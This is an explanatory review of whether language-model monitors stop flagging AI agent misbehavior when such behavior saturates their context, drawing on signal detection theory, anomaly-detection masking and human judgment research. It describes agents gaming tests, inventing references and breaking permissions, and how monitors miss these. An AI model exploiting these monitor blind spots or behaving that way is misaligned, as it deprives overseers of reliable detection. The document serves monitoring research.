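# Do AI monitors stop flagging bad behavior when it is everywhere in their context?

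## What a monitor does and how a change in its standard is measured

A model-based monitor is a language model that reads what another AI system did and judges whether that system misbehaved. Companies and researchers use monitors because AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by writing code, calling tools or sending messages, produce far more text than people can check. The misbehavior a monitor has to catch ranges from blatant, such as an agent changing a file's permissions against its instructions, to subtle, such as an agent filling a memo with invented references after its instructions mentioned that nobody would verify them. Monitors are one kind of judge, a language model that grades anything from student answers to restaurant reviews, and much of the evidence about monitors comes from research on judges in general.

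The share of bad behavior in what a monitor reads varies. If agents mostly behave well, the monitor reads long stretches of good work with a rare exception. But an agent that has found a way to cheat may cheat on every task, and an engineer may give the monitor transcripts that an earlier filter selected as suspicious. In these cases nearly everything the monitor reads is bad, and it may no longer flag behavior that it would have flagged among mostly good work.

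### What the monitor reads and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the monitor sees one case. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the monitor a task and one response to it, and required only a true or false answer. In a second version, the monitor also had to name the kind of misbehavior, rate its severity and quote the evidence. Other monitors return a number. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies agents that may leak a protected value in a team chat. Its monitor, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, reads the operator's instructions, the task and the agent's history so far, writes out its reasoning and ends with a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Someone must then choose the score at which a case is flagged, whereas a true-or-false monitor has a cutoff that nobody set by hand.

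The model's context is everything it reads before it answers. Three common situations fill that context with behavior other than the item being judged.

One context that can fill with bad behavior is a long transcript of a single agent. When the monitor judges step forty, for example, it has already read the previous thirty-nine. Those earlier steps are partly evidence, because if the agent lied at step three, the monitor has a reason to look harder at step forty.

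Another is a batch, with many transcripts or comments in one prompt and one verdict for each. People do this to save money, since separate requests would each repeat the same instructions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, studied batches of 25 items. When the model writes its verdict on the twelfth item, it has read the other 24 and has already written eleven verdicts. On two ambiguous tasks, rating the harm in social-media comments and grading short answers, replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions on the item under test. Replacing the texts of the other items changed 9 to 26%.

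*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which looks for the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning, deliberately batches several solutions into one prompt, arguing that models often judge more reliably when they can compare. It also reports a failure mode caused by in-context learning from the batch. Another kind of batching grades a single answer on several criteria in one call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that this made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more permissive, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

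The remaining way is a running conversation, where items arrive one after another in the same chat and the monitor's earlier answers stay in its context. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tests this arrangement by giving the model the same item once in a clean conversation and once after a history of answers that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

### The question, stated exactly

An experimenter can measure a change in a monitor's standard by placing an identically worded item in two contexts of the same length and comparing the verdicts. Few of the surrounding items are bad in the first context, and most are bad in the second.

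Transcript length has to stay fixed because it can affect a monitor's accuracy on its own. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied agent transcripts from 2 to 64 turns and found that two of seven monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones. Their scores on short sessions did not predict this decline. An experimenter who lengthened the transcript by adding more bad behavior could easily mistake such a decline for tolerance.

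Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if its verdict on an item stays the same whatever the item's neighbors, their order or the item's position. The models they tested were not separable. Reshuffling the same 2,000 items into new random batches changed 11 to 22% of decisions on the two ambiguous tasks for the five main models, which had 4 to 9 billion parameters. That was 6.5 to 13.3 points more than renaming the items or rewording the instructions did. On star ratings for reviews, an easy task, only 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions changed. Because the batches were random, the result shows that an item's neighbors affect its verdict, but not whether bad neighbors shift verdicts in a particular direction on average.

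The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of items that are actually bad. The term can refer to the share in the world or the share in the monitor's context, and the two can differ. A monitor that reads one item per prompt has no information about the base rate in the world beyond what its instructions mention, so a change in that rate alone can't change its verdict on a given item.

### Misses, false alarms and the criterion

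A monitor can fail to flag a bad item or flag a good one. The miss rate is the share of bad items it fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items it flags. Because each rate is calculated separately, over only bad or only good items, adding more bad items does not by itself change either rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates two causes of these errors. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the standard account in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each item produces some amount of evidence, which for a monitor can be thought of as a degree of suspicion. Bad items produce more evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the distributions for good and bad items overlap. The monitor flags an item when the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. So a monitor may err because the distributions overlap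 a lot, which is poor discrimination, or because its criterion is too high or too low.

Let H be the hit rate (the share of bad items flagged, so one minus the miss rate) and F the false alarm rate. Let z be the inverse normal function, which turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

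c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first quantity, d', is the distance between the two averages and measures discrimination. The second, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means the monitor leans toward not flagging.

Suppose a monitor flags 84% of bad items and 16% of good ones. Then d' = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. If the criterion rises by half a standard deviation and the distributions stay the same, the hit rate falls to 69% and the false alarm rate to 7%. The monitor now misses 31 bad items in a hundred instead of 16, but d' is still 2. It tells good from bad as well as before but requires more evidence before it flags an item.

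This is why a fall in the number of flags is so hard to read. Imagine 100 items, half of them bad. The starting monitor flags 50. Here are three different monitors that each flag 38:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Flags per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 50 |
| Same discrimination, higher criterion | 0.69 | 0.07 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 38 |
| Better discrimination | 0.75 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 38 |
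| Worse discrimination | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 38 |

Only the first of the three monitors has become laxer without changing in any other way. The second has nearly stopped flagging innocent behavior, and the third has become somewhat worse at telling bad behavior from good. A test made up entirely of bad items would not distinguish the three either, because it has no false alarms to count. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a similar problem in people, where quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion has changed. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

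The formulas make d' independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and the second condition looks doubtful for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on 168,000 trials of factual discrimination and estimated the ratio of the two widths. The ratio would be 1 if the widths were equal, but it was between 0.52 and 0.63 for the instruction-tuned models. With a ratio of 0.6 and the averages two units apart, raising the criterion by half a unit from the same starting point moves the computed d' from 1.6 to 1.8, even though the evidence is unchanged. A small change in d' therefore deserves little weight when c has changed a lot.

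A graded score avoids much of this problem. With a 0-to-10 scale, an experimenter can try every cutoff and plot hits against false alarms. The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random bad item scores higher than a random good one, and it does not depend on the cutoff. In Xie and Alanwar's harm task, Google's small Gemma-4 E4B flagged 49% of comments when it read them one at a time and 31% when it read them in batches, while its AUROC went from 0.827 to 0.835. IBM's Granite dropped from 59% to 43%, also with no loss of AUROC. GLM-4 stayed at 48%, and Qwen3-4B rose from 58% to 60%. Gemma-4 and Granite apparently raised their criterion when reading in batches, a change that AUROC alone would not show.

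A criterion shift explains only part of the disagreement between batch and single-item verdicts for those two. When Xie and Alanwar adjusted the cutoff so that batches produced as many flags as single items, about half of the disagreement remained. Some comments had moved up and others down. Both d' and c describe a population of items, so they can stay the same while verdicts on individual items change in opposite directions.

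### What monitors do with one item at a time

AutoMonitor-Bench is the natural source of ordinary error rates for monitors. It holds 3,010 samples in 1,505 pairs, each with a bad and a good response to the same kind of task. The bad responses cover safety and permission violations, answers changed by a misleading hint, and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how someone checks the task. For the hint cases, Yang and colleagues kept only examples where the same model answered correctly without the hint and gave the wrong answer with it, so that plain mistakes would not count as misbehavior.

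Among the 22 models tested as monitors, the open-source ones had miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Across all 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. This is roughly what one would expect if the models differ a lot in their criterion. They must also differ in discrimination, or the correlation would be much stronger. A few models struck a fair balance between the two kinds of error.

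Half the samples were bad, but the monitors judged each one in a separate prompt containing only one task and one response. The leaderboard therefore doesn't measure how surrounding bad behavior affects a monitor's judgments.

A follow-up test in the same paper comes a little closer. Yang and colleagues put a few labeled examples, some good and some bad, in front of the item. Applying the two formulas to their pooled error rates gives the following, with the figure for the plain prompt first in each cell and the one with examples second:

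| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 → 0.18 | 0.32 → 0.48 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.1 → −0.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.36 → 0.46 | 1.4 → 1.3 | −0.3 → −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 → 0.22 | 0.41 → 0.35 | 1.2 → 1.2 | −0.4 → −0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.39 → 0.29 | 0.8 → 1.1 | −0.1 → 0.0 |

A handful of labeled cases lowered the criterion for two models and raised it for the other two. Qwen3-14B also got somewhat better at telling the cases apart. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly shifts the operating point, and the results for the first three models support this. The examples were a mixture of good and bad, so the test doesn't show what a context of mostly bad ones would do. It does suggest that one answer is unlikely to hold for all models.

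### What a flag is worth at a given base rate

The base rate has one effect that involves no change in the monitor at all. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 action sequences in which a monitor must foresee an unethical act before it happens, uses this formula, where π is the base rate:

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad. If a monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and 8% of items are bad, then out of 100 items it correctly flags about 7 and wrongly flags about 9, for a precision of 44%. When 50% of items are bad, the same monitor has a precision of 90%, and when 80% are bad, its precision is 97%.

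The 8% base rate is a stand-in, based on the rough share of chatbot requests that are malicious. As the paper acknowledges, it is not the rate at which AI systems misbehave, but the lesson about rare events doesn't depend on the exact figure. *PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as useful if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and its precision is at least 70% at the 8% base rate. None of the seven models in its main comparison met this lenient standard. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had perfect precision but missed 31% of the unethical cases. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags would have been wrong.

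The best criterion depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, where H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, precision is 31% at an 8% base rate. Raising c to 0.5 increases precision to 47% but nearly doubles the misses. At an 80% base rate, the same change adds just as many misses per hundred bad items but increases precision only from 95% to 98%.

The raw number of flags is even more misleading. The monitor with c = 0 flags about 21 items in 100 when 8% are bad and about 70 when 80% are bad, although its standard is the same in both cases. If its criterion gradually rose to c = 0.5 between the first case and the second, it would still flag 57 items in the second. A dashboard of flag counts would make the monitor look stricter, even though it was letting through bad items that it used to catch.

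Measuring a change in the monitor's standard requires comparing its verdicts on the same good and bad items in different contexts. As the context gets worse, the monitor may flag fewer of these items, because bad behavior has become normal or because a moderately bad act looks mild next to a terrible one. In that case c rises, with more misses and fewer false alarms. The monitor may instead flag more items, because a run of bad cases leads it to expect another. Then c falls, and more good items are flagged by mistake. Or the verdicts may stay the same, because the monitor's standard comes from training and doesn't depend on the context.

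## Why common misbehavior could become the baseline: the lesson of anomaly detection

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that finds items unlike the rest, such as a fraudulent payment, a scratched part on a production line or a seizure in a recording of brain activity. Anomalies are rare and often of a kind nobody has seen before, so engineers usually can't train a detector on labeled examples of them. Instead, they give it a reference set of normal items, and the detector scores each new item by how much it differs from that set. This goes wrong if the reference set already contains the anomalies that the detector should find, because they then count as normal. Such a set is called a contaminated baseline.

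A monitor's context might work as such a sample. After reading thirty-nine steps in which an agent cheats, the monitor may conclude that agents normally cheat in this setting, so more cheating at step forty would look ordinary. It is uncertain whether language models treat their context this way, but it is easier to work out how much damage it would do if they did.

### The arithmetic of masking

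Take the simplest possible detector. It describes each item by one number, computes the mean and standard deviation of the sample, and flags anything more than three standard deviations above the mean. Suppose good items have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, bad items cluster around 6 with the same spread, and a share e of the sample is bad. The sample's mean is then 6e and its variance is 1 + 36e(1 − e), where the 1 is the spread inside each cluster and the rest comes from the distance between the clusters. A typical bad item, at 6, gets the z-score

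z = 6(1 − e) / √(1 + 36e(1 − e))

This is 6 in a clean sample and falls to about 5.1 when 1% of the sample is bad, 2.6 at 10%, 0.95 at 50% and 0.3 at 90%. It drops below the cutoff of 3 once about 7% of the sample is bad.

The bad items haven't changed, but at 10% they have raised the mean only to 0.6 while doubling the standard deviation to 2.06. Statisticians call this masking, because the anomalies hide one another. At 90%, a good item has a z-score of −2.6, so the good items have become the outliers.

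This detector misses even blatant misbehavior once it is common enough. If the bad cluster moves from 6 to a much larger distance, its z-score rises only toward a ceiling of √((1 − e)/e), which is 3 when 10% of the sample is bad, 2 at 20% and 1 at 50%. Once a tenth of the sample is bad, a typical bad item can't exceed the cutoff of 3 however extreme it is, because more extreme bad items also increase the standard deviation used to calculate the z-score.

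This kind of masking changes only the criterion. On the original scale, the cutoff rises from 3 when the sample is clean to 6.8 when 10% of it is bad. The miss rate rises from about 0.1% to 78%, and false alarms nearly vanish. The order of the items, the d' of 6 and the AUROC all stay the same.

### Robust statistics and where they stop working

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a few bad data points can't ruin. The usual replacements for the mean and standard deviation are the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the items from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal the standard deviation for a normal distribution. The table gives the scores under both methods for a typical bad item, with a value of 6, and a typical good item, with a value of 0.

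| Share of sample that is bad | Bad item, mean and SD | Bad item, median and MAD | Good item, mean and SD | Good item, median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1 | 5.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 5.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.67 | −0.95 | −0.67 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.1 | −2.6 | −5.1 |

At 10% contamination, the robust detector still flags the bad items easily, but at 30% their scores are close to the threshold. The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of the sample that must be replaced with arbitrary values to move the statistic arbitrarily far. For the mean this share is effectively zero, since a single extreme value is enough. For the median and the MAD it is one half, but the robust score of a bad item declines well before contamination reaches that level. Still, the robust score does not have the ceiling that limits the ordinary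 z-score. If the bad items sat at 20 instead of 6, their robust score would be about 10.6 at 30% contamination, while their ordinary z-score would remain at 1.5.

When more than half the items are bad, the robust method makes the problem worse. At 90% bad, the median lies among the bad items, and the good items score −5.1, which is farther out than the ordinary method would put them.

A cleverer formula wouldn't fix this. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, use the standard description of a contaminated sample, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber:

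sample = e × (bad distribution) + (1 − e) × (good distribution)

Swapping the names of the two distributions and replacing e with 1 − e leaves the sample exactly the same. A sample with 90 items near 6 and 10 near 0 could come from a setting where 10% of items are bad or from one where 90% are. Any procedure that receives only the sample must return the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Anyone who treats the majority as normal is therefore making an assumption that the sample alone cannot confirm.

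Other assumptions could break the tie. Patra and Ben Taieb describe the common assumption that normal items cluster together while anomalies scatter. If that holds, even a minority of good items might stand out as the one tight cluster. But this is a poor assumption for AI agents, because an agent that has found a way to fool its tests will probably use the same trick repeatedly, and the bad behavior then forms the tightest cluster in the sample.

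### What contamination does to trained detectors

Most practical detectors use more than one number to describe an item. A nearest-neighbor detector, for example, measures how far a new item lies from the most similar items in the reference set. A few undetected anomalies in that set can do harm without moving any average, because a new anomaly that resembles them has close neighbors and looks normal. This changes how the detector ranks items, so discrimination falls as well. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *IMPACT* for detectors trained on time series, which learn to treat test anomalies as normal when they resemble anomalies in the training data, and so miss more of them.

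Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, measured the cost on 47 tables of data from a public benchmark, ADBench. They ran each detector once with a reference set of normal items only and once with a reference set that contained anomalies at the table's own rate. These are some of the mean AUROCs, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

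| Detector | How it scores an item | Clean | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k nearest neighbors | Distance to the closest reference items | 85.1 | 73.9 |
| Local Outlier Factor | Density around the item compared with its neighbors | 82.9 | 65.4 |
| Isolation Forest | Number of random splits needed to separate it from the rest | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| COPOD | How far its values lie in the tails | 74.5 | 74.4 |

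The detectors that look most closely at individual neighbors do best on clean data and lose the most when it is contaminated. Contamination was probably modest in most of these tables, since the median anomaly rate that Patra and Ben Taieb cite for ADBench is 5%. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because the two conditions also split the data differently. The test set contained every anomaly in the clean condition but only about 30% of them in the contaminated one. Two weaker detectors scored more than ten points higher in the contaminated condition, so the split may affect the scores a good deal.

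*Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a better test of how the amount of abnormal training data affects a detector. The researchers trained a detector on surveillance video of a pedestrian walkway, varying the share of abnormal frames in the training data and keeping the test set fixed. When the detector treated all its training data as normal, its AUROC fell from 85.2 with 10% abnormal frames to 76.0 with 20% and 66.6 with 30%.

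The worst case is when the item being tested is already in the baseline. PatchCore, a detector of manufacturing defects, stores features of supposedly normal images in a memory bank and compares new images with them. Patra and Ben Taieb contaminated its training data with 10% defective images and left those same images in the test. On ViSA, a set of product photographs, PatchCore's AUROC was 27.2, far below chance, meaning it tended to rate defective products as more normal than intact ones. Two other detectors in the same test still scored above 86, so the failure comes from how PatchCore uses its memory bank. A long agent transcript can come close to this setup if the agent repeats one exploit in nearly the same words at every step, because the context then contains many near copies of the step the monitor is judging.

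### Cleaning the sample

Several methods try to work out which items in a contaminated sample are bad. Latent Outlier Exposure, the method that Qiu and colleagues proposed, trains a detector with two objectives, one for normal items and one with the opposite effect for anomalies. The total it minimizes is

Σ [(1 − y) × normal loss + y × anomaly loss]

where y is 1 for an item treated as an anomaly and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows the true values of y, so the method guesses them. It ranks the items by how much worse they fit the normal objective than the anomaly objective, marks a fixed share at the top as anomalies, updates the detector and ranks them again. The user has to supply that share. On pictures of clothing with 10% contamination, a detector that ignored the problem lost 9.7 AUROC points relative to clean training. Filtering out suspected anomalies reduced the loss to 5.6 points, and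 Latent Outlier Exposure reduced it to 1.8.

The guesses can also make detection worse. On the pedestrian video at 20% contamination, the version of the method that counts each suspected anomaly as fully anomalous scored 59.6, compared with 76.0 for the detector that made no correction for contamination. A softer version, which counts each suspect as half normal and half anomalous, scored 79.2. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and its score fell to 71.5 at 30% contamination.

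IMPACT, a 2026 method by Zhou and colleagues, starts with a small set of labeled anomalies, ten for each known type. It estimates how removing each training item would change the detector's error on held-out data, and it relabels items that appear to increase this error as anomalies. On a large set of brain recordings with seizures, with 2% contamination, IMPACT had an AUROC of 82.9. Dropping these items instead of relabeling them gave 82.6, while leaving them in the training data with their original "normal" labels gave 71.4. Nearly all of the benefit on these recordings therefore came from no longer counting these items as normal, rather than from using them as examples of anomalies.

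Latent Outlier Exposure needs a starting detector that already ranks many of the bad items as odd, which a detector is unlikely to do if most items are bad. IMPACT takes its held-out data from the same contaminated training set, so it probably also relies on most of that set being good, although the labeled anomalies give it some independent information.

Patra and Ben Taieb take a different route with a method called EPHAD. It leaves the contaminated detector alone and corrects its output with evidence from elsewhere:

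corrected normality score = detector's normality score + (outside evidence / β)

The constant β sets how much weight the detector keeps. For photographs, the evidence came from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which compared each picture with phrases such as "flawless" and "damaged". For simulated thermal images of a solar power plant, it came from two rules engineers had written about normal operation, including one that temperatures shouldn't jump between consecutive images. A detector trained on clean plant data scored 94.9, and 10% contamination lowered this to 90.5. The rules scored only 69.5 on their own, but adding them raised the contaminated detector's score to 93.5. Poor evidence can also make a detector worse, as when adding CLIP's judgment to a strong detector of industrial defects lowered its AUROC from 89.1 to 69.4.

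The solar plant result matters for monitors because even weak rules recovered about two thirds of the loss. A rule written in advance doesn't change with the share of bad items in the sample, so it can provide a fixed standard that the sample lacks.

### Transformers that read the baseline as context

The detectors described so far learn their baseline in training or store it in a separate memory. A newer family more closely resembles a language model monitor. These detectors are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and they read an entire table as context, then evaluate a new row without changing their weights.

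The best known is TabPFN. Its developers trained it on a huge number of synthetic tables, generated from random systems of cause and effect, to predict the missing labels of some rows from the labels of the others. They didn't train it to find anomalies. In 2025, Shen and colleagues introduced FoMo-0D, which they trained on synthetic anomaly-detection tasks. Bershtman and Cohen didn't include FoMo-0D in their comparison, so they measured how much contamination worsens detection only for detectors built on TabPFN and similar general models.

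They took TabPFN's internal representation of each row and measured its distance to the nearest reference rows. Because TabPFN reads the reference set as context, contamination can affect both the representation of every row and the later comparison between rows. With a contaminated reference set, this plain version scored 74.1, and nearest neighbors on the raw data scored 73.9, so large-scale pretraining by itself gave no noticeable protection.

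A step that Bershtman and Cohen call soft cleaning helped most. It gives each reference row a trust weight, which is lower the farther the row lies from its own neighbors, and divides distances to that row by the weight. As a result, a new item close to an isolated row no longer looks normal. Soft cleaning added 2.8 points, and two other changes to how the model processes the table added another 2.8, bringing the score to 79.7. Their full method, FOCUS, which also adjusts TabPFN's weights on the reference set, scored 85.9 with a clean reference set and 80.0 with a contaminated one. Contamination therefore lowered its score by 5.9 points, compared with 11 for raw nearest neighbors.

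Soft cleaning looks for rows that are isolated from their 50 nearest neighbors, so it would give high trust to a tight group of more than 50 similar anomalies. Masking can therefore also occur in this more sophisticated detector.

### How far the analogy reaches

All of these detectors start from a reference set that someone has declared to be mostly normal. A language model monitor usually has much more to work with, including a written policy, the agent's instructions, and knowledge from training about what lying, cheating and sabotage are. Whether an agent invented its references does not depend on how many other agents did the same. In the arithmetic above, a monitor with a policy corresponds to a detector with its cutoff fixed at 3 on the original scale, which misses about 0.1% of bad items at any level of contamination. A later section covers how firmly trained standards hold, but the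 anomaly detection results do not suggest that a model with a usable standard of its own must abandon it.

Some instructions do ask the monitor to compare behavior with the rest of the sample. If the prompt asks which transcripts are unusual, or which step is out of character for this agent, the monitor is right to leave out common misbehavior. When 90% of agents invent references, inventing them isn't unusual. The fault lies with whoever wrote the prompt. The word "suspicious" is riskier because it can mean either "unlike the others" or "suggestive of wrongdoing". When misbehavior is rare, both meanings pick out roughly the same items, so a prompt that uses the word can work well for months and then fail when misbehavior spreads.

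A monitor may also need the sample to fill gaps in the policy. Words like "excessive" and "reasonable" don't specify an amount, but a model that has just read forty transcripts has forty examples of what agents typically do. A scale from 0 to 10 leaves a similar gap if it doesn't describe what a 4 or a 7 looks like. Local customs are even harder to judge, because whether an agent may write to a shared folder, for example, often depends on a company's practice, and the monitor may have only the transcripts to learn it from. In that case, the monitor can't tell a widespread violation from a custom.

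So the argument is strongest for borderline acts, vague policies and prompts that call for a comparison, and weakest for acts that the policy plainly forbids. In the arithmetic, more than half of the fall in the bad item's z-score happens before contamination reaches 10%. If a monitor builds its baseline in a similar way, an experimenter should see the effect without filling the context with bad behavior, and raising the share of bad behavior from 0% to 10% should have a larger effect than raising it from 50% to 90%.

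The experiments use tables, images, video and sensor readings, and none tests a language model reading transcripts. Patra and Ben Taieb note that studies of contamination typically cover rates from 0% to 20%, so the claim about contexts where most behavior is bad relies on the arithmetic and the swapping argument, with little direct measurement.

One result from the previous section does fit this explanation. In Xie and Alanwar's harm task, Gemma-4 flagged far fewer comments in batches than one at a time but ranked them just as well. About half of each batch was harmful by the model's own one-at-a-time judgments, and the simple z-score detector would also raise its threshold in such a batch while preserving the ranking. But two of the other models showed no such drop, and there were no mostly harmless batches for comparison. Gemma-4 may flag less whenever it reads many comments at once, whatever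 they contain.

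## Why a borderline act could look better after worse ones: relative judgment in people and models

The anomaly detectors in the previous section miss common misbehavior because they infer what is normal only from the sample. Even a judge with its own idea of misbehavior could flag less of it as it spreads, if it rates each act against the acts around it. An agent that overspends its budget by 5% may look careless when other agents stay within their budgets, but fairly disciplined when they spend three times their budgets. Psychologists call this shift contrast, because the judgment of an act moves away from the acts around it. They have studied it in people for decades, and there is now some evidence of it in language models.

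### What people do when a category becomes rarer or more common

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on how people apply a category when its members become rare. In the simplest, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each one was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share started to fall after 200 dots and was 6% from dot 351 onward. By the end, the second group called dots from the middle of the range blue more often than they had at the start, while the first group's judgments hardly changed.

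The same thing happened when students sorted 800 computer-generated faces into threats and non-threats. In the task closest to a monitor's, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. At first a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, a third clearly fine and a third ambiguous. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. When the clearly unethical share fell to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

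The effect was hard to remove. It appeared when the share of blue dots fell suddenly, and when students knew in advance that it would fall. In another version, the experimenters told some students to give the same answer whenever a dot was repeated, and offered some of those students a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. Both groups' judgments still shifted, least among students who could earn the bonus and, surprisingly, most among those who got only the instruction. If models behave similarly, telling a monitor in its prompt to keep its standard constant may not help much.

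For monitors, the reverse case matters more, where bad behavior becomes more common. Levari and colleagues tested an increase once, with 22 students judging whether dots were blue. As the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, the students became less likely to call a mid-range dot blue. A monitor that reacted the same way would flag fewer borderline acts as misbehavior spread. Judgments of clearly blue dots changed little, so the monitor should still flag blatant misbehavior.

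The study supports this less strongly than its fame suggests. The share of blue dots never exceeded 50%, so nobody judged dots when most were blue, and the experimenters never raised the share of threatening faces or unethical proposals. Ethical judgments would probably shift in both directions, as color judgments do, but these experiments don't show it.

### Range and rank

One explanation comes from range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. As Albrecht and Spektor explain in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, the theory combines two comparisons. One is where an item lies between the lowest and highest values in its context, and the other is how it ranks among the items there. In symbols, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

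judgment = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

range value = (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

frequency value = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

Suppose a judge gives both comparisons equal weight and flags any act with a judgment above 0.5. It reads eleven acts, one of which has a severity of 5 on a fixed scale. The table shows how it judges that act and a more serious one, with a severity of 8, in two contexts.

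| Severities in the context | Judgment of the 5 | Judgment of an 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly mild: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Mostly severe: 0, 2, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The act of severity 5 has a range value of 0.5 in both contexts, because both run from 0 to 10. Its frequency value falls from 0.8 to 0.2, since eight of the other ten acts are milder in the first context and only two are milder in the second. So the judge flags it among mostly mild acts but not among mostly severe ones. The act of severity 8 also gets a lower judgment in the second context, but the judge flags it both times.

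This differs from masking in anomaly detection, where even a blatant act can escape detection once enough others resemble it. The two explanations also differ in how the effect grows with the share of bad acts. If every good act ranks below the borderline one and every bad act above it, the frequency value is one minus the share of bad acts, so going from 80% to 90% bad lowers it as much as going from 0% to 10%. Most of the effect of masking occurs before 10%. The range value depends only on the extremes, so a single atrocious act can lower it, but further acts just as atrocious don't lower it any more.

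Levari later tested the theory by making one category rarer while extending its range, and Albrecht and Spektor report that this reduced or eliminated the shift. The arithmetic above gives the same result. If the worst act in the mostly mild context had a severity of 25 instead of 10, the borderline act's range value would fall to 0.2 and its judgment to 0.5, which is no longer enough for a flag.

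In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, Mühlbauer replicated the color shift in two experiments and found that both range-frequency theory and a model in which people keep adjusting their cutoff predict its size and time course. Mühlbauer also had people judge how similar colors were, without naming any category. Those judgments changed too when 90% of the colors came from one category, which suggests that context affects how the colors look as well as where people put the cutoff.

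### The last item and the last answer

A rival account needs no ranking of the whole context. Robert Wilson proposed in 2018 that each judgment depends on what came shortly before it. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, give the model, which for the ethics task amounts to

log-odds of answering "unethical" = β₀ + β₁ × current item + β₂ × past items + β₃ × past answers

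The log-odds of a probability p is log[p / (1 − p)], so 0 means an even chance. β₀ is the person's general leaning. The terms for past items and past answers are running totals in which recent trials count most. People judge each item in contrast to past items, so a proposal looks better after a terrible one. Past answers have the opposite effect, because people tend to repeat them. If the contrast effect is stronger, a context full of unethical proposals makes the next one look acceptable.

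Devine and colleagues gave the dots and ethics tasks to 60 younger and 60 older adults. The older group shifted less in both, and in the model, their stronger tendency to repeat earlier answers explains part of the difference.

On this account, a flagged act makes the next act look milder, but the flag itself makes another flag more likely. *The push–pull of serial dependence effects* (Sadil, Cowell and Huber, 2023) analyzed five sets of data in which people reproduced the tilt of a striped pattern. In all five, answers leaned toward the previous answer. In the two sets with enough data to separate the effects, answers also leaned away from the previous pattern. An analysis that looks for only one of these effects can miss it, even when both are strong, because they offset each other. A monitor whose flag rate stays steady in a context full of bad behavior might therefore have a steady standard,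 or it might have two biases that cancel in that context but might not in another.

People also seem to keep track of how often they give each answer. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% in two conditions. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original study. They called fewer of those dots blue when a message after each dot told them whether they were right. Lyu and colleagues computed signal detection measures by treating the two halves of the color range as the correct answers. The criterion moved in opposite directions in the two conditions, while d' stayed much the same.

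Their explanation is that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback instead notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. If the same reasoning holds when a category becomes more common, people would flag less without feedback and more with it.

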